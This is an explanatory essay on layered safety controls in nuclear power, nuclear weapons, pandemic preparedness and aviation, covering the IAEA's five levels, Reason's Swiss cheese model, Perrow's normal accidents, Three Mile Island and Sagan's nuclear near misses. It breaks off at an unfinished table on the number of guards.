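# Layered controls against catastrophic technologies: the record of nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness

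## What layered controls are

Layered controls are safeguards that stand one behind another, so that one failure does not lead straight to disaster. Societies use them for hazards whose worst outcome nobody would accept even once, such as a reactor meltdown, the theft of a nuclear weapon or the escape of a dangerous virus. A layer, or barrier, can be a steel wall, an alarm, a trained crew or a rule about who may open a door. Engineers call the policy of relying on several layers defence in depth, and they need several because no safeguard works every time. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, points out in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that if any one layer were perfectly reliable, the others would be unnecessary. Safety therefore depends on how the layers perform together, which is much harder to judge than how each performs alone.

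### From the trenches to the reactor

The name comes from the First World War. In 1916 the German army on the western front was trying to hold its forward trenches almost regardless of casualties, and it crowded them with men well within range of the British and French guns. *The Dynamics of Doctrine* (Lupfer, 1981) describes the new doctrine that the German high command issued on 1 December 1916. Commanders were to hold the front edge thinly and arrange their forces in three zones. An outpost zone gave warning and broke up small attacks. Behind it lay a battle zone, 1,500 to 3,000 metres deep, where the main fight would happen, and behind that a rearward zone. Attackers who broke through moved away from their own artillery and towards steadily stronger defenders, who then counterattacked. The Germans took part of this from a French document they captured in 1915, which described thin outposts,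 scattered strongpoints and sheltered reserves.

The doctrine depended on good execution. Its first serious test came in April 1917 at Vimy Ridge, which the Germans lost, although the wider Allied attempt to break through failed. Stachelbeck (2017), in *"Lessons learned" in WWI*, blames the loss on leadership errors and flawed implementation of the new principles.

American engineers carried the military vocabulary into nuclear work, as Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts in the agency's *Defense in Depth*. At Hanford, the site in Washington state that made plutonium for the wartime bomb project, the people responsible for safety used "lines of defense" to mean trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. Behind the backup shutdown system they added a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor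 to save the operators' lives. The earliest use of "defense in depth" that Wellock finds is from 1958, also at Hanford. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, applied the phrase to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

The idea reached civilian regulation before the phrase did. In 1957 the AEC published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, known as WASH-740. The report calculated what the worst accidents at a typical reactor with a thermal output of 500 megawatts would do to people and property. It also set out a licensing principle, which *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) quotes at length. Under this principle, if a run of failures destroyed the reactor core and released its radioactive contents, the public would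 still be safe "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". These were the steel vessel around the core and the building, or "vapor shell", around the vessel. The AEC conceded that such buildings "are not impregnable", but it considered them strong enough for any credible accident.

The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that early US reactor safety rested on a qualitative philosophy with three principles: defence in depth, conservative design, and a fixed list of accidents that every plant had to withstand. Safety was a matter of judgement, and accident frequencies were not calculated from the failure rates of parts.

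### The five levels

A nuclear plant must always control the reactor's power, cool the fuel and confine the radioactive material. The fuel needs cooling even after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms, or fission products, keep decaying and producing heat. In a water-cooled reactor, four physical barriers confine the radioactive material: the fuel material itself, the metal cladding around it, the sealed circuit that carries the cooling water, and the containment building.

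Physical barriers are not enough on their own, because they need protection too. For this reason, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental nuclear body in Vienna, set out five levels of protection in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), which is still the standard account. Each level comes into play when the one before it fails.

Level 1 keeps the plant running normally. It includes the choice of site, generous design margins, proven materials, good maintenance and well-trained staff. Level 2 detects and corrects departures from normal operation. Automatic systems limit power, pressure and temperature, control-room instruments alert operators to faults, and inspectors test equipment for wear.

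Level 3 deals with accidents that the designers foresaw, which together form the "design basis". The standard example is a broken coolant pipe. Emergency systems start automatically to keep the core from overheating, while the containment holds in whatever escapes from the pipe.

Level 4 is for conditions worse than the plant was designed for, such as the loss of every copy of a safety system or an extraordinary flood. The main aim is to keep the containment intact. Operators improvise within a prepared plan, and may feed the cooling system with any fresh water they can find. Some plants also have filtered vents to relieve pressure in the containment, or fill it with inert gas so that hydrogen cannot burn. Level 5 assumes that a large release has happened. Authorities outside the plant measure radiation, tell people to shelter or leave, and control what food they eat.

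The early scheme had only three levels. Accident management and emergency planning grew in importance after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Studies of severe accidents had shown that trained people often have hours to act between the first fault and the point when nobody can save the core.

The trench analogy does not hold for where the defences are strongest. The German army expected its front line to give way and grew stronger towards the rear, whereas the IAEA gives first priority to prevention. It reasons that a plant becomes less predictable the further it strays from normal conditions, so late measures are generally less effective than early ones. (How to divide money between the levels is a separate dispute.) The IAEA also forbids operators to keep running a plant with one element missing because the others remain, and it does not accept a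 good accident plan as an excuse for a design flaw at an earlier level.

Some failures cannot be backed up by a second level of defence. The AEC counted the pressure vessel as a line of defence in 1957, but designers cannot count on independent levels behind it if it bursts suddenly. To prevent this, they rely on the choice of steel, regular inspection and extra safety margin.

Specialists do not agree on what counts as a layer. Drouin and colleagues reviewed some sixty years of NRC documents and found inconsistent uses of the term. For instance, it is unclear whether two duplicate sets of equipment within one system make two layers or one. They also found almost no guidance on how to decide whether a plant has enough defence in depth.

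### Epidemics and nuclear weapons

Public health has comparable layers, though few officials would describe them as levels. Safe laboratories and farms keep a new pathogen from reaching people. Surveillance, the routine collection of test results and reports of illness, finds the first cases. Isolating the sick and tracing their contacts then lowers the reproduction number, which is the average number of people each case infects. The outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1. Vaccines lower it further, treatment keeps patients alive, and recovery work restores hospitals, schools and trade. These layers mostly operate at the same time, whereas a reactor's emergency cooling starts only after something else fails. A measure that stops only half of infections can still be very useful, because other measures can act on the rest.

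With nuclear weapons and the material for making them, the danger comes more often from people than from equipment failure. Material accounting compares recorded amounts with inspectors' measurements to reveal whether any material is missing. Locks, fences and guards keep outsiders away. Two-person rules prevent anyone from reaching a weapon or carrying out a critical step alone, and command procedures require crews to confirm that an order is genuine before they act on it.

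| Task | Reactor | Epidemic | Nuclear weapons and material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trouble from starting | Level 1: sound design, construction and operation | Safe laboratories and farms | Locks and guards; two-person rules |
| Notice it early | Level 2: control systems, alarms, inspection | Surveillance | Accounting for material |
| Stop it growing | Level 3: emergency safety systems; Level 4: accident management | Isolation and tracing; vaccines | Command procedures that stop a false or unauthorised order; armed response to a theft |
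| Limit the harm and rebuild | Level 5: shelter, evacuation, food controls | Treatment; recovery | Little beyond general civil defence and medical aid |

The match is rough, and the last row is the most telling. Nearly all the layers around a weapon come before the explosion.

The layers around a nuclear site can also look more numerous than they are. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that fences, doors and sensors all serve to detect or delay an intruder, and that detection and delay are useful only if a response follows. If no guards are on the way, even five fences only delay the intruder.

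### Reason's Swiss cheese

The best-known picture of layered safety comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compares each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese. Ideally each slice would be solid, but real ones have holes that, unlike those in cheese, keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice is solid at that spot. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through them all.

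Reason gives two origins for the holes. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots, surgeons and control-room staff, and their effects are usually brief. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, managers and the writers of procedures. Some of them, such as understaffing or fatigue, provoke errors. Others are lasting weaknesses in a defence, such as an alarm that nobody trusts, and can lie dormant for years. Engineers need the narrower idea of a latent failure, which is a fault that goes unnoticed in a layer until someone needs that layer. An inspector can find and fix a bad alarm in advance, but nobody can foresee exactly which slip an operator will make.

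The Swiss cheese picture has no numbers, so it cannot show whether four slices are enough. It also presents the holes as lining up by chance, but a thief or saboteur does not rely on chance. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random and contrasts this with deliberate action. The picture also does not allow for a new slice that weakens the old ones, for example by making the system harder to understand.

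The drawing's most serious omission is that a single cause can open holes in several layers at once, as happened in Reason's own example. At Chernobyl in 1986, he writes, the operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. The same people opened all of these holes on the same night, so the holes did not line up by chance. Reason's text allows for this, since he traces such acts back to conditions higher up in the organisation, but the drawing shows separate slices with separate holes. The omission matters because, as *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns, the assumptions in an accident model shape what investigators look for and therefore what they find.

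### Independence and the product rule

Redundancy means having more than one component or team that can do the same safety job. Drouin and colleagues use the example of a ship. Four reasonably reliable engines are less likely to leave it without power than a single engine, however well made. Diversity means doing the job by different means. If some of the ship's engines run on diesel and others on nuclear steam, bad diesel fuel cannot stop them all. Independence means that one layer's failure does not make another's more likely. Drouin, in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, gives the example of pumps that have separate pipes and sit in separate compartments.

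Common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several layers at once, destroys the layers' independence. To protect duplicate equipment from a fire or flood, the IAEA recommends separating it with distance and solid walls. Distance doesn't help against a design error or maintenance mistake, because identical pumps in separate rooms still share the flaw. The remedy in that case is to use diverse equipment.

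Independence matters so much because of a simple piece of arithmetic. If layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances:

P(all three fail) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

If three layers each fail 1 time in 10, the first fails in 100 of every 1,000 challenges. The second fails in 10 of those 100, and the third in 1 of those 10. Together, the three mediocre safeguards fail 1 time in 1,000.

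The IAEA points out a second benefit. When the levels are independent, each needs only moderate reliability, and engineers can observe moderate failure rates in practice. A few dozen tests give a fair idea of whether a layer fails 1 time in 10, but it takes thousands of tests to show that a single barrier fails only 1 time in 1,000.

The step from 100 failures to 10 assumes that the second layer does no worse in the 100 cases where the first has failed than in the other 900. If whatever defeated the first layer also weakens the second, multiplying the failure rates underestimates the risk, sometimes enormously, and engineers use a separate formula to correct for this. Regulators know about the problem but do not demand complete independence. In its *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), the IAEA asks for levels that are independent "to the extent reasonably practicable".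 Its advisers reported in *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) that the concept remains valid but that plants need to apply it more strongly, with adequate independence between levels. They added that small modular reactors might be more prone to common-cause failure, since several units on one site can share a control room or a pool.

There are at least four views on whether layered controls work. One is that several imperfect layers make catastrophe rare if people keep them separate and well maintained. Another is that each added safeguard complicates the system and so creates new ways for it to fail. A third is that removing or reducing the hazard is better than adding protection around it. A fourth is that a failure will eventually get through any set of controls, so societies should prepare to absorb it and rebuild.

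## The case that layers make catastrophe rare

Under the product rule, defenders of layered controls can accept mediocre layers, as long as the layers fail independently. Their case also depends on people keeping the layers working for decades. The evidence that people can do this comes from organisations, above all airlines, that run dangerous technology every day and seldom have a serious accident.

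### Three chances to stop an extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply the idea to the largest loss there could be. They count three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild if it does. The probability p that a particular risk causes human extinction by, say, 2100 is then

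p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Unlike the usual product rule, this formula does not assume that the layers are independent. The chance g covers only cases in which prevention has already failed, so a cause that weakens both layers makes g larger. The formula therefore holds for every risk, so it cannot show that any of the three numbers is small.

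Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that the worst risks have a realistic chance of passing all three layers, a point they call somewhat obvious. The probabilities of passing each layer are multiplied together, so one tiny probability makes the overall probability tiny. An engineered virus released by terrorists could plausibly pass all three because the attackers are trying to defeat prevention, the virus spreads without further help, and travellers carry it almost everywhere people live. A nuclear war that began with a false alarm would get past the response layer differently. Command systems let a few decisions release enormous force, so the damage could reach global scale in a step or two. There would be few chances to intervene, but blocking even one such step would be very valuable.

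They also argue that planners should compare relative reductions in the three chances, not absolute ones. Suppose c is 0.1, g is 0.2 and e is 0.05:

| Change | Calculation | p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Halve any one factor | 0.001 ÷ 2 | 0.0005 |
| Cut 0.04 from c | 0.06 × 0.2 × 0.05 | 0.0006 |
| Cut 0.04 from g | 0.1 × 0.16 × 0.05 | 0.0008 |
| Cut 0.04 from e | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 | 0.0002 |

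The same cut of 0.04 has such different effects because it removes 20% of g, 40% of c and 80% of e. A planner should therefore ask which factor the next sum of money can reduce by the largest percentage.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' advice to spread a large budget over all three layers depends on diminishing returns. Suppose the first million spent on any layer halves its chance of failure, the second removes a quarter of what is left, and the third removes a tenth. Spending three million on one layer would cut the chance that all three layers fail to about 34% of its starting value (0.5 × 0.75 × 0.9). Spending one million on each layer would cut it to 12.5%. Splitting a total budget of only one million would gain nothing, and they accept that defence in depth tends to be the best policy only when the total budget is fairly large.

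Large asteroids are an exception. If one hits, the catastrophe is almost certain to be global, so g is close to 1 and almost no amount of spending on response would halve it. The money should go to finding and deflecting asteroids, and to securing food production for the aftermath of an impact.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that the model leaves out interactions between layers. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment. Restrictions that halved g would then also raise e, and p would fall by less than half. An outside event can also weaken a defence before anyone needs it. The deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision at Tenerife in 1977, followed a terrorist attack at another airport. Diverted aircraft crowded the taxiways, so the airport could not keep taxiing aircraft off the runway.

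Another objection is that the earlier layers deserve more money than the model allocates to them. Of 1,000 risks with the values in the table, on average 100 cause a catastrophe, 20 of those become global and one ends in extinction. Halving c avoids 50 catastrophes, ten of them global. Halving e avoids half an extinction on average and none of the other disasters. Both measures have the same effect on p, but anyone who also cares about the 99 catastrophes that humanity survives should favour prevention, and then response. The model treats the layers equally because it counts only extinction, which would make little sense for a reactor or a chemical plant, where extinction is not the worry.

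### Organisations that rarely fail

Nobody has data on how often humanity survives global catastrophes, so evidence that layered controls work has to come from smaller hazards. In the 1980s a group of American researchers studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow had recently argued that accidents are normal in complex, fast-moving systems. He and the political scientist Scott Sagan later criticised the group's more hopeful conclusions.

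*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on two US Navy aircraft carriers, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*, which the researchers followed through training and across the Pacific. A carrier seems a poor place to rely on layered controls because jets land on a short, moving deck close to fuel and live weapons, many of the crew are about 20 years old, and almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months.

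The best evidence in the study concerns the cables that stop a landing jet. Four engines control the cables, and separate teams in separate compartments set each engine for the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. As many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening in. A setting that is too heavy can tear out the aircraft's hook, while one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the deck into the sea. In April 1987 the *Enterprise* took its 250,000th landing, which meant about a million settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one.

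Rochlin and colleagues credit several practices. During a landing, almost everyone involved communicates constantly over several channels, and experienced listeners react at once to anything out of the routine. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must halt flight operations on seeing a danger, and is not penalized for being wrong. Many people know jobs besides their own, so they can take over if a team fails. Training is continuous, and when the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw higher risks to the crew and equipment. They even see a benefit in crew turnover, because newcomers question routines that a settled crew might follow carelessly.

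Air traffic control, which the group also studied, takes the opposite approach in some respects. It depends on long training, careful selection and stable teams, and it keeps wide margins, such as five miles between aircraft. If both kinds of organisation are highly reliable, neither stable nor rotating staff can be essential, so it is hard to tell which practices produce the safety. *Organizing for Reliability* describes a gun drill that still included a step for holding the horses long after the horses had gone, and suggests that highly reliable organisations probably also keep practices that no longer serve a purpose.

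The researchers also chose these organisations because they were successful. To show that the practices cause reliability, they needed to compare them with organisations that had more accidents, and in 1987 they acknowledged that such comparisons were far from complete. They also couldn't tell how many errors the cross-checks caught, because the Navy did not document wrong settings that someone corrected in time. The teams might have made a million settings without losing an aircraft because the listeners caught hundreds of errors, or because there were very few errors to catch.

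Success in one part of an organisation may not extend to the rest. *Organizing for Reliability* cautions that the units in the original studies may not represent the larger organisations around them. The *Enterprise* had recently run aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, and Rochlin and colleagues suspected an unusually demanding exercise was partly to blame. Roberts thought the navigation bridge, which worked under more formal rules, would benefit from the flight deck's rule that anyone may call a halt. For air traffic control, *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* reports a gap between the theory and practice.

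### The record of commercial aviation

Airlines provide better evidence because many organisations have counted their accidents for decades. In 1929 there were 51 fatal commercial crashes, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate there would now be more than 7,000 a year, as Downer notes in *Book Review*, a review of Carl Macrae's study of airline safety, *Close Calls*.

A modern flight has many layers of protection. Manufacturers duplicate critical systems, airlines train crews for emergencies, and controllers keep aircraft apart. If the controllers fail, an onboard device signals the pilots to climb or descend. If an aircraft still leaves the runway, clear ground and breakable structures make the people inside more likely to survive.

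These layers sometimes fail. In January 2025 a regional jet approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Later, when another Army helicopter seemed to be crossing the landing path, controllers told two airliners in a row to break off their landings. The journalist James Fallows cites this caution as an example of aviation's layered approach and contrasts it with a breakdown at Newark, where controllers depended on data from a single copper wire.

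Airlines and regulators also try to learn from failures that hurt nobody. In the United States, pilots and controllers can report their own errors and close calls in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. NASA does not regulate airlines, so people have less reason to fear punishment. Shared reports can also reveal a growing hazard before it causes a crash. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that reports of satellite-navigation jamming in its incident database rose 67% between 2023 and 2025. Reports of spoofing, in which someone sends aircraft false position signals, rose 193%. Airliners have other ways to navigate, but this interference weakens one of their layers.

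Flying has become much safer over the long run. *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, from MIT News, gives figures that Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated for passengers worldwide, including deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
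| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Fatal accidents have also become less frequent. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the fatal accident rate for jets was 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the decade before. IATA, which also counts propeller airliners, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million for 2012–2016.

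The latest year was worse than average. IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, about one per 4.8 million flights, and 394 deaths on board, roughly twice the five-year average. Most of those people died when Air India flight 171 crashed shortly after take-off in June. Boeing leaves this crash out because its cause was still undetermined when the company compiled its figures. Including it would barely change Boeing's accident rate, which is based on 31 fatal accidents over the decade, but would raise the number of deaths on board by more than a fifth.

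Progress may also have slowed. IATA calculates a "fatality risk", which weights each fatal accident by the share of people on board who died. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) puts the five-year average at 0.21 per million flights in 2016, 0.12 in 2019 and 0.12 again in 2025. Accidents are so rare that a few crashes can hide a trend, so the apparent slowdown may just be bad luck.

It is harder to prove that the layers caused the improvement. Barnett suggests that collision-avoidance systems, training and regulators all contributed, but the study measured outcomes and did not test explanations. Comparisons between aircraft help a little. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives a ten-year average of 0.12 fatal accidents per million flights for third-generation jets and 0.04 for the fourth generation. The newer jets have an extra layer against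 loss of control, computers that stop pilots from exceeding safe limits of speed and angle. But they are also younger, and different airlines may fly them.

Similar doubts apply to the other comparisons. Airlines that pass IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for the rest, but the unaudited airlines mostly fly smaller propeller aircraft, which have more accidents anyway. Accident investigation is also supposed to improve safety, but the regional figures are mixed. African states completed only 19% of the accident reports required of them for 2019–2023, and African airlines have the highest accident rate of any region. But the former Soviet states in IATA's grouping completed the largest share, 81%, and their airlines' accident rate is well above the world average.

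Boeing's figures suggest that the later layers save lives. In 2016–2025, accidents destroyed 81 jets or damaged them beyond economic repair, and nobody died in 57 of those accidents. Before 2016, nobody died in about half of such accidents. Some of the damage was minor, since an old aircraft may not be worth repairing. In Toronto in February 2025, a jet overturned on landing and slid along the runway upside down, but all 80 people on board got out. IATA also describes several recent accidents in which a layer was missing, and rigid obstacles near runways probably killed people who would otherwise have survived.

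### Why aviation is a favourable case

Airlines have unusually many failures to learn from. Of the 306 jet accidents that Boeing counts for 2016–2025, 275 killed nobody. Engineers can see from common problems, such as tail strikes and faulty landing gear, which defences are weakening, and can fix a fault before it combines with others. The number of flights also lets regulators measure safety directly. At one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, the world's airlines have about seven a year. A technology equally safe per use but used only 1,000 times a year would have a fatal accident about every 5,600 years, so its operators could not learn from experience whether their layers were that good. Downer (2016) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that we can know how reliable jetliners are, but not how reliable nuclear reactors are.

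The damage from a single plane crash is also limited. The Air India crash killed 260 people, including 19 on the ground, but other airlines kept flying and investigators were able to look for the cause. The industry could therefore keep operating when one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings, and use those crashes to improve its defences. With an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, the first complete failure could kill millions, and there might be no later decades in which to reduce the rate.

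## The case that added safeguards create new failures

An extra safeguard is also an extra part, and it can break, mislead the people who rely on it or disturb the parts around it. The product rule leaves out these effects, so it implies that another layer can never hurt, because the other layers are still there if it fails. The American sociologist Charles Perrow came to doubt this after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

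### Complexity and coupling

One of the two system properties in Perrow's theory is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see or quickly understand. In *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984), Perrow gives the example of an oil tanker that scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where the tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into that room, then past a shaft seal into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew turned hoses on the fire, and the water spread the oil.

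Tight coupling means events follow one another so fast and in such a fixed order that nobody can stop a failure from spreading. People in a loosely coupled system can wait, reorder the steps or find a substitute, but in a tightly coupled one they mostly have only the backups that designers built in.

A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow describes a dam as tightly coupled but simple, since engineers can understand why it is failing even if they cannot stop the failure. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argues that in such systems, small failures will eventually combine in a way that defeats the safeguards. He calls this a system accident, or "normal accident", meaning that it is inevitable but not necessarily frequent.

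Perrow argues that safety devices add complexity. A backup pump needs its own valves, wiring, sensors and tests, each connected to other parts. He cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who blamed common-cause failures on complexity that engineers had often added to prevent them. Safety measures can also tighten coupling. After Three Mile Island, many people wanted warnings to travel faster between nuclear plants. Perrow replied in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that if some seventy plants and all their suppliers and regulators shared every fault at once, they would receive more signals than they could handle.

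A safeguard can also cause an accident directly. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe the 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor. Perrow thinks the cause was probably a faulty valve that staff had already tried to fix. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should. But the fuel was still giving off heat, and the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam. It should have closed within seconds, but stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.

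A light in the control room indicated that the valve was shut, but it showed only whether the valve had received a signal to open or close. Engineers had added the light after an earlier failure of the same valve. Backup pumps had started, but no water reached the steam generators for eight minutes because valves on both lines were closed. Someone had probably forgotten to reopen them after a test. The delay made little difference to the outcome, but it gave the crew another problem to work out while more than a hundred alarms sounded.

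As the pressure fell, emergency pumps began pouring about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The crew watched the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that normally keeps the pressure steady with a cushion of steam above its water. The level was rising, which suggested that the system had too much water. Operators had learned never to let the tank fill completely, because they might then lose control of the pressure and damage the plant. Less than five minutes into the accident, they cut the emergency flow to a small fraction of its initial rate.

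In fact the reactor was losing water. What remained was starting to boil, and the steam was pushing water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer. No instrument showed how much water covered the core. The main coolant pumps later began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, so the crew switched them off too. It took two hours and 22 minutes for someone to close a second valve behind the stuck one, and about half the core melted.

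The containment building kept in almost all the radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 millirem from a chest X-ray.

Perrow counts four failures, each of which the crew could easily have handled if it had occurred alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, presumably the light. The accident supports his claim that a safeguard can mislead people, but it is weaker evidence that the plant had too many safeguards. A light that showed the valve's real position would have helped. The emergency pumps would have saved the core if the crew had left them running, and the containment worked even though the crew did not understand what was happening.

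Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, concludes that management failures readily explain the accident, although Perrow also claimed that nobody could have prevented it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators cut the emergency cooling, as later happened at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse operators were lucky, because the reactor was running at only 9% of capacity and they found the fault in time. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote a memo proposing to warn other plants. Colleagues misunderstood it, lost track of it or gave it low priority, and the warning had still not gone out when Three Mile Island's core melted.

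Perrow knew about the memo and thought it looked important only in hindsight. Utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of significant events a year. Some Babcock & Wilcox experts also feared that the proposed advice would cause operators to overfill the pressurizer. The company issued the advice after the accident, but following it proved dangerous at another plant, and the instructions were changed back to something closer to the old ones. This is a fair defence of the people who ignored the memo, but it doesn't show that the accident was unforeseeable, since a few engineers had foreseen it.

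### Near misses in the US nuclear forces

Scott Sagan sought a broader test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces. High-reliability theorists, the researchers who had studied aircraft carriers, attributed safe operation to training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level. The nuclear forces had strong reasons to adopt all three. Sagan compared each incident with what the two theories would predict.

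One of his main cases concerns the radar station at Thule in Greenland, which scanned for Soviet missiles. A Soviet attack might have begun by destroying the station, and headquarters would have had trouble telling that from a broken telephone line. The Strategic Air Command therefore kept a B-52 bomber flying near Thule so that its crew could check whether the base had been destroyed.

A B-52 near Thule proved useful in 1961, when headquarters lost contact with its early-warning stations. The communication lines were supposed to be independent, so commanders had to consider an attack, and bomber crews started their engines. According to NICAP's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started*, a list of nuclear false alarms, the B-52's crew then radioed the Thule station and reported that nothing had happened. All the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

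In 1968 the B-52 serving as a backup check on the radar station crashed about seven miles from the base. Had it hit the station, headquarters would have lost the radar and its backup at once, just as it would in an attack. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) uses the case to show that the link between a safeguard and its backup may not be obvious. But the same patrol had resolved an alarm seven years earlier, so the two incidents are not enough to tell whether the patrols made nuclear war more or less likely.

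On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence of a military site for an intruder. He had heard that Soviet saboteurs might be about, so he fired and set off the alarm. At an air base in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, one that meant war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them. A precaution against sabotage had set off preparations for war because the two alarm systems were badly connected.

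Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate and added to Perrow's explanation, arguing that the organisations often failed to learn from accidents, partly because each had its own interests to protect. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his conclusion that the military had "less success than we knew" but more than anyone should reasonably have expected.

No accidental nuclear war took place, and a high-reliability theorist can point out that in most near misses a person or device stopped the sequence. Nobody knows how many errors the safeguards caught without leaving a record. Sagan looked for near misses and the carrier researchers looked for success, so we can't estimate from either study how often layers fail. Sagan does show that a record free of catastrophe can hide many lesser failures, some of them caused by the safeguards themselves.

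### Do more guards mean more security?

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could make the sites less secure in three ways.

Common-mode error, his term for common-cause failure, is the possibility that an added part brings with it a fault that can destroy everything. Sagan's example is an aircraft engine. More engines make it less likely that all of them stop, but more likely that one catches fire and brings the aircraft down. Suppose that each engine stops on 1 flight in 1,000, has a fatal fire on 1 in 100,000, and can keep the aircraft flying alone. If the engines stop independently, the number of crashes per million flights is roughly:

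| Engines | All engines stop | Fatal fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 40 | 40 |

The second engine makes the aircraft much safer, but each one after that makes it more dangerous because any engine could start a fire. Adding guards carries a similar risk, since each new recruit might be working for the terrorists.

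Social shirking occurs when people take less care because they expect someone else to do the job. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the designer Don Norman suspects that it contributed to the loss of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had helped review the craft.

Overcompensation means offsetting a safety improvement by taking more risk. Norman gives the example of drivers who go faster once they have seat belts. At nuclear sites, managers who feel well protected may expand their dangerous work.

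Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, accepted all three mechanisms and added others. For instance, a site that hires in a hurry may check recruits less carefully. But in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) argued that such mechanisms prove only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards wouldn't help. Sagan had not claimed that the mechanisms proved more guards wouldn't help.

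Adding guards can also improve security in some ways. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, so a bigger force might make each of them more willing to fight. One traitor is a disaster in a force of five facing three attackers, but may hardly matter in a force of 20. A larger force also has enough people to apply a two-person rule to critical tasks.

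Bunn then changed the numbers in Sagan's illustration of shirking. One guard has a 75% chance of success, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's chance. If e is each guard's chance and n is the number of guards, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to Sagan's assumption and Bunn's three alternatives.

| Effect of each added guard on the others | 1 guard | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
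|---|---|---|---|---|---|
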